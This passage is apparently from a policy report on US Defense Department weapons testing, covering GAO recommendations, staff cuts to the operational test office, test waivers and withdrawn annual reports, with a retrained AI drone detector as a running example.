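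The division also runs a council where the services and agencies discuss shared problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, such as guidance on generative AI, took priority. Officials from four parts of the Department said they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Department agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, eight days after GAO published its report.

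### Thirteen recommendations on test policy

In its December 2025 review, GAO compared the Department's test policies with four practices it had found at leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (virtual copies of a product), and collecting users' opinions throughout development. The Department's policies for software and urgent purchases partly followed these practices. Its policies for the two routes that receive most of the money, major programmes and the middle tier of acquisition (a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding), mostly did not.

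The detector is on the software pathway, where policy already requires repeated testing. That requirement might not apply if the Air Force bought the detector as one component of a larger base-defence system on another pathway.

GAO also examined eight programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not sought testers' advice on the acquisition strategy, the document that shapes the contract. GAO made 13 recommendations, most of them for rules on early advice from testers, repeated testing and formal agreements with users.

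| Addressed to | Number | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Department's two test offices | 3 | Partly agreed with all |
| The Department's acquisition office | 1 | Agreed |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed, but said that existing policy already covered parts of two |
| Army | 3 | Agreed |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two; rejected one |

The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because its programmes already consult fleet operators when they choose the missions and conditions to test. GAO replied that this doesn't commit anyone to collecting feedback throughout testing. For the detector, the Navy's approach might mean asking guards once what they need from an alarm. The kind of agreement GAO wants would also require asking them after each release whether they still trust it.

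Several of the replies depend on somebody else acting first. The test offices said they lacked the authority to require testers' advice on acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its policy. The Navy also preferred to wait for the Department. Eight months later, the Department and the services had addressed none of the 13 recommendations, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

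GAO's case has limits. Commercial companies don't face an enemy trying to defeat their products, so their methods may not transfer fully. GAO also did not estimate what the changes would cost and save, although the Department asked. The evidence that late involvement delays access to data is more direct, because it comes from the Department's own testers.

### Cuts to the operational test office

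On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to reduce its staff. The press gave very different figures for the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provides a breakdown of authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
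| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

*The totals are sums of GAO's figures.*

By this count, the office lost 59 of its 89 civilian posts and had regained 15 by January. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94, including 82 civilians, which is compatible with 89 authorised civilian posts if a few were vacant.

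GAO's table shows civilian posts falling from 89 to 30 in June 2025, a cut of about two-thirds. The letter from members of Congress cites another page of the same GAO report for a fall from 126 to 30, or about three-quarters. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported a cut of nearly 100 posts, which matches the letter's figures but not the table's. The table doesn't account for the other 37 posts, but it is the safer source because it lists the posts by area.

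The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 5.8 just after them, then fell to 3.8 by January. This measure is crude because it leaves out military staff and contractors and treats every post as equally useful. Action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. An expert on ships who takes over the drone detector may not think to ask how many times the testers have used the core.

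The office lost more than staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages test data for the office, and a stoppage on a support contract interrupted access to those data for about two months, long enough for two new versions of the detector. The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Military Times reports that the office eliminated its deputy director posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, and that the director was working to turn them into supervisory posts one rank lower. The old rank had put the deputies on a more equal footing with the military officers who ran the programmes.

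Action officers also feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

Their most serious warning was that units might receive weapons with undocumented flaws. The warning deserves some caution because it comes from people who had more work after their colleagues left, and because GAO's published summary names no weapon that reached its users with such a flaw. But the lack of an example is weak reassurance, since a smaller office would also be less likely to find one.

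### Speed, savings and independence

Hegseth's memo argued that the office's redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of good weapons. GAO did find in June 2025 that delivery was slowing, with 79 major programmes expecting to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes. Air Force test officials said that programmes historically had to wait for a signed report to learn what a test had found, which is a delay that testers do cause. With the detector, that wait could outlast the version under test.

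When a long programme fails a test near its end, testing didn't necessarily cause the delay. GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it often reveals trouble that began years earlier with optimistic plans. Cutting the test would bring the delivery date forward without fixing the fault.

The memo also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. The members of Congress wrote that the Department had given them no analysis to support the reorganisation, and they asked for the source of that figure. Abolishing 59 civilian posts could account for only a small part of it, since each post would have to cost over $5 million a year to account for all of it. Most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as contracts for expert support. They may be real, but achieving them that way would mean cutting the expertise that critics say the office has lost.

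The claim of duplication is harder to dismiss, since the office analyses the same data as the services' own test agencies. A second review may well be unnecessary for a small software update, but it is useful for a major weapon because the service that wants the weapon does not control the review. Test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun were among the scandals that led Congress to create the office.

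Bringing testers in earlier is the better-supported way to save time, because it addresses a delay that testers have described. It also takes more of their hours at the start of a programme, so it is hard to combine with deep staff cuts.

Congress has pushed back by requiring the Department, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In a statement accompanying a separate spending law, lawmakers told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times.

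### The power to waive tests

The Barrier Removal Board, which came out of the January 2026 AI strategy, can waive test requirements that don't come from statute. This suits a changing system badly. Statute requires the operational test office to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, but the Department's manuals set most of the requirements for testing a retrained model after fielding, including the monitoring plan, the triggers for new tests and the independent test dataset. The board could therefore waive nearly all the checks on the detector's next twelve versions while leaving its first test unchanged.

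Such a board can be useful. A requirement written for a fighter aircraft can be absurd for a scheduling tool, and a quick waiver is better than a year of requests for exceptions. But a waiver is dangerous if it outlasts the reason for granting it. The TEMP should record each waiver with the evidence it removes, an expiry date and the name of the official who accepted the risk. The programme should also keep its contract rights to data and parameters. Keeping these rights costs little once the contract is signed, and without them the testers couldn't resume their work when the waiver expired.

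Developmental testing is also less independent than it was. In August 2025, the Department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. The Under Secretary already oversaw developmental testing, so the same official is now responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and part of the testing that might delay it.

### Annual reports out of public view

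The operational test office's unclassified annual reports describe what it found in major programmes. All of these reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. The members of Congress said it was unclear what justification the Department had for this.

They argue that Congress always intended the reports to be public, but the passage of law they quote requires only that, when a report is classified or controlled, the director also submit to Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing. The Department might therefore comply with that passage without posting anything online, although requiring a freely shareable version would make little sense if nobody outside government were meant to read it.

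Some information has to stay secret, such as the detector's weak spots, but these reports were already unclassified. Without them, researchers and journalists can't easily compare a supplier's claims with the government's findings, or check whether a fault reported one year was still there the next. Copies of older reports may survive elsewhere, but they don't cover new tests.

Congress and GAO can still demand the results, but they work more slowly. GAO published its review of the cuts 13 months after Hegseth's memo, when the detector would have been through 13 versions. The drone programme could inform outsiders sooner by publishing how many versions it had tested, how many had failed and how many scheduled tests were overdue. Publishing those numbers would not reveal to an attacker where the cameras are weak.
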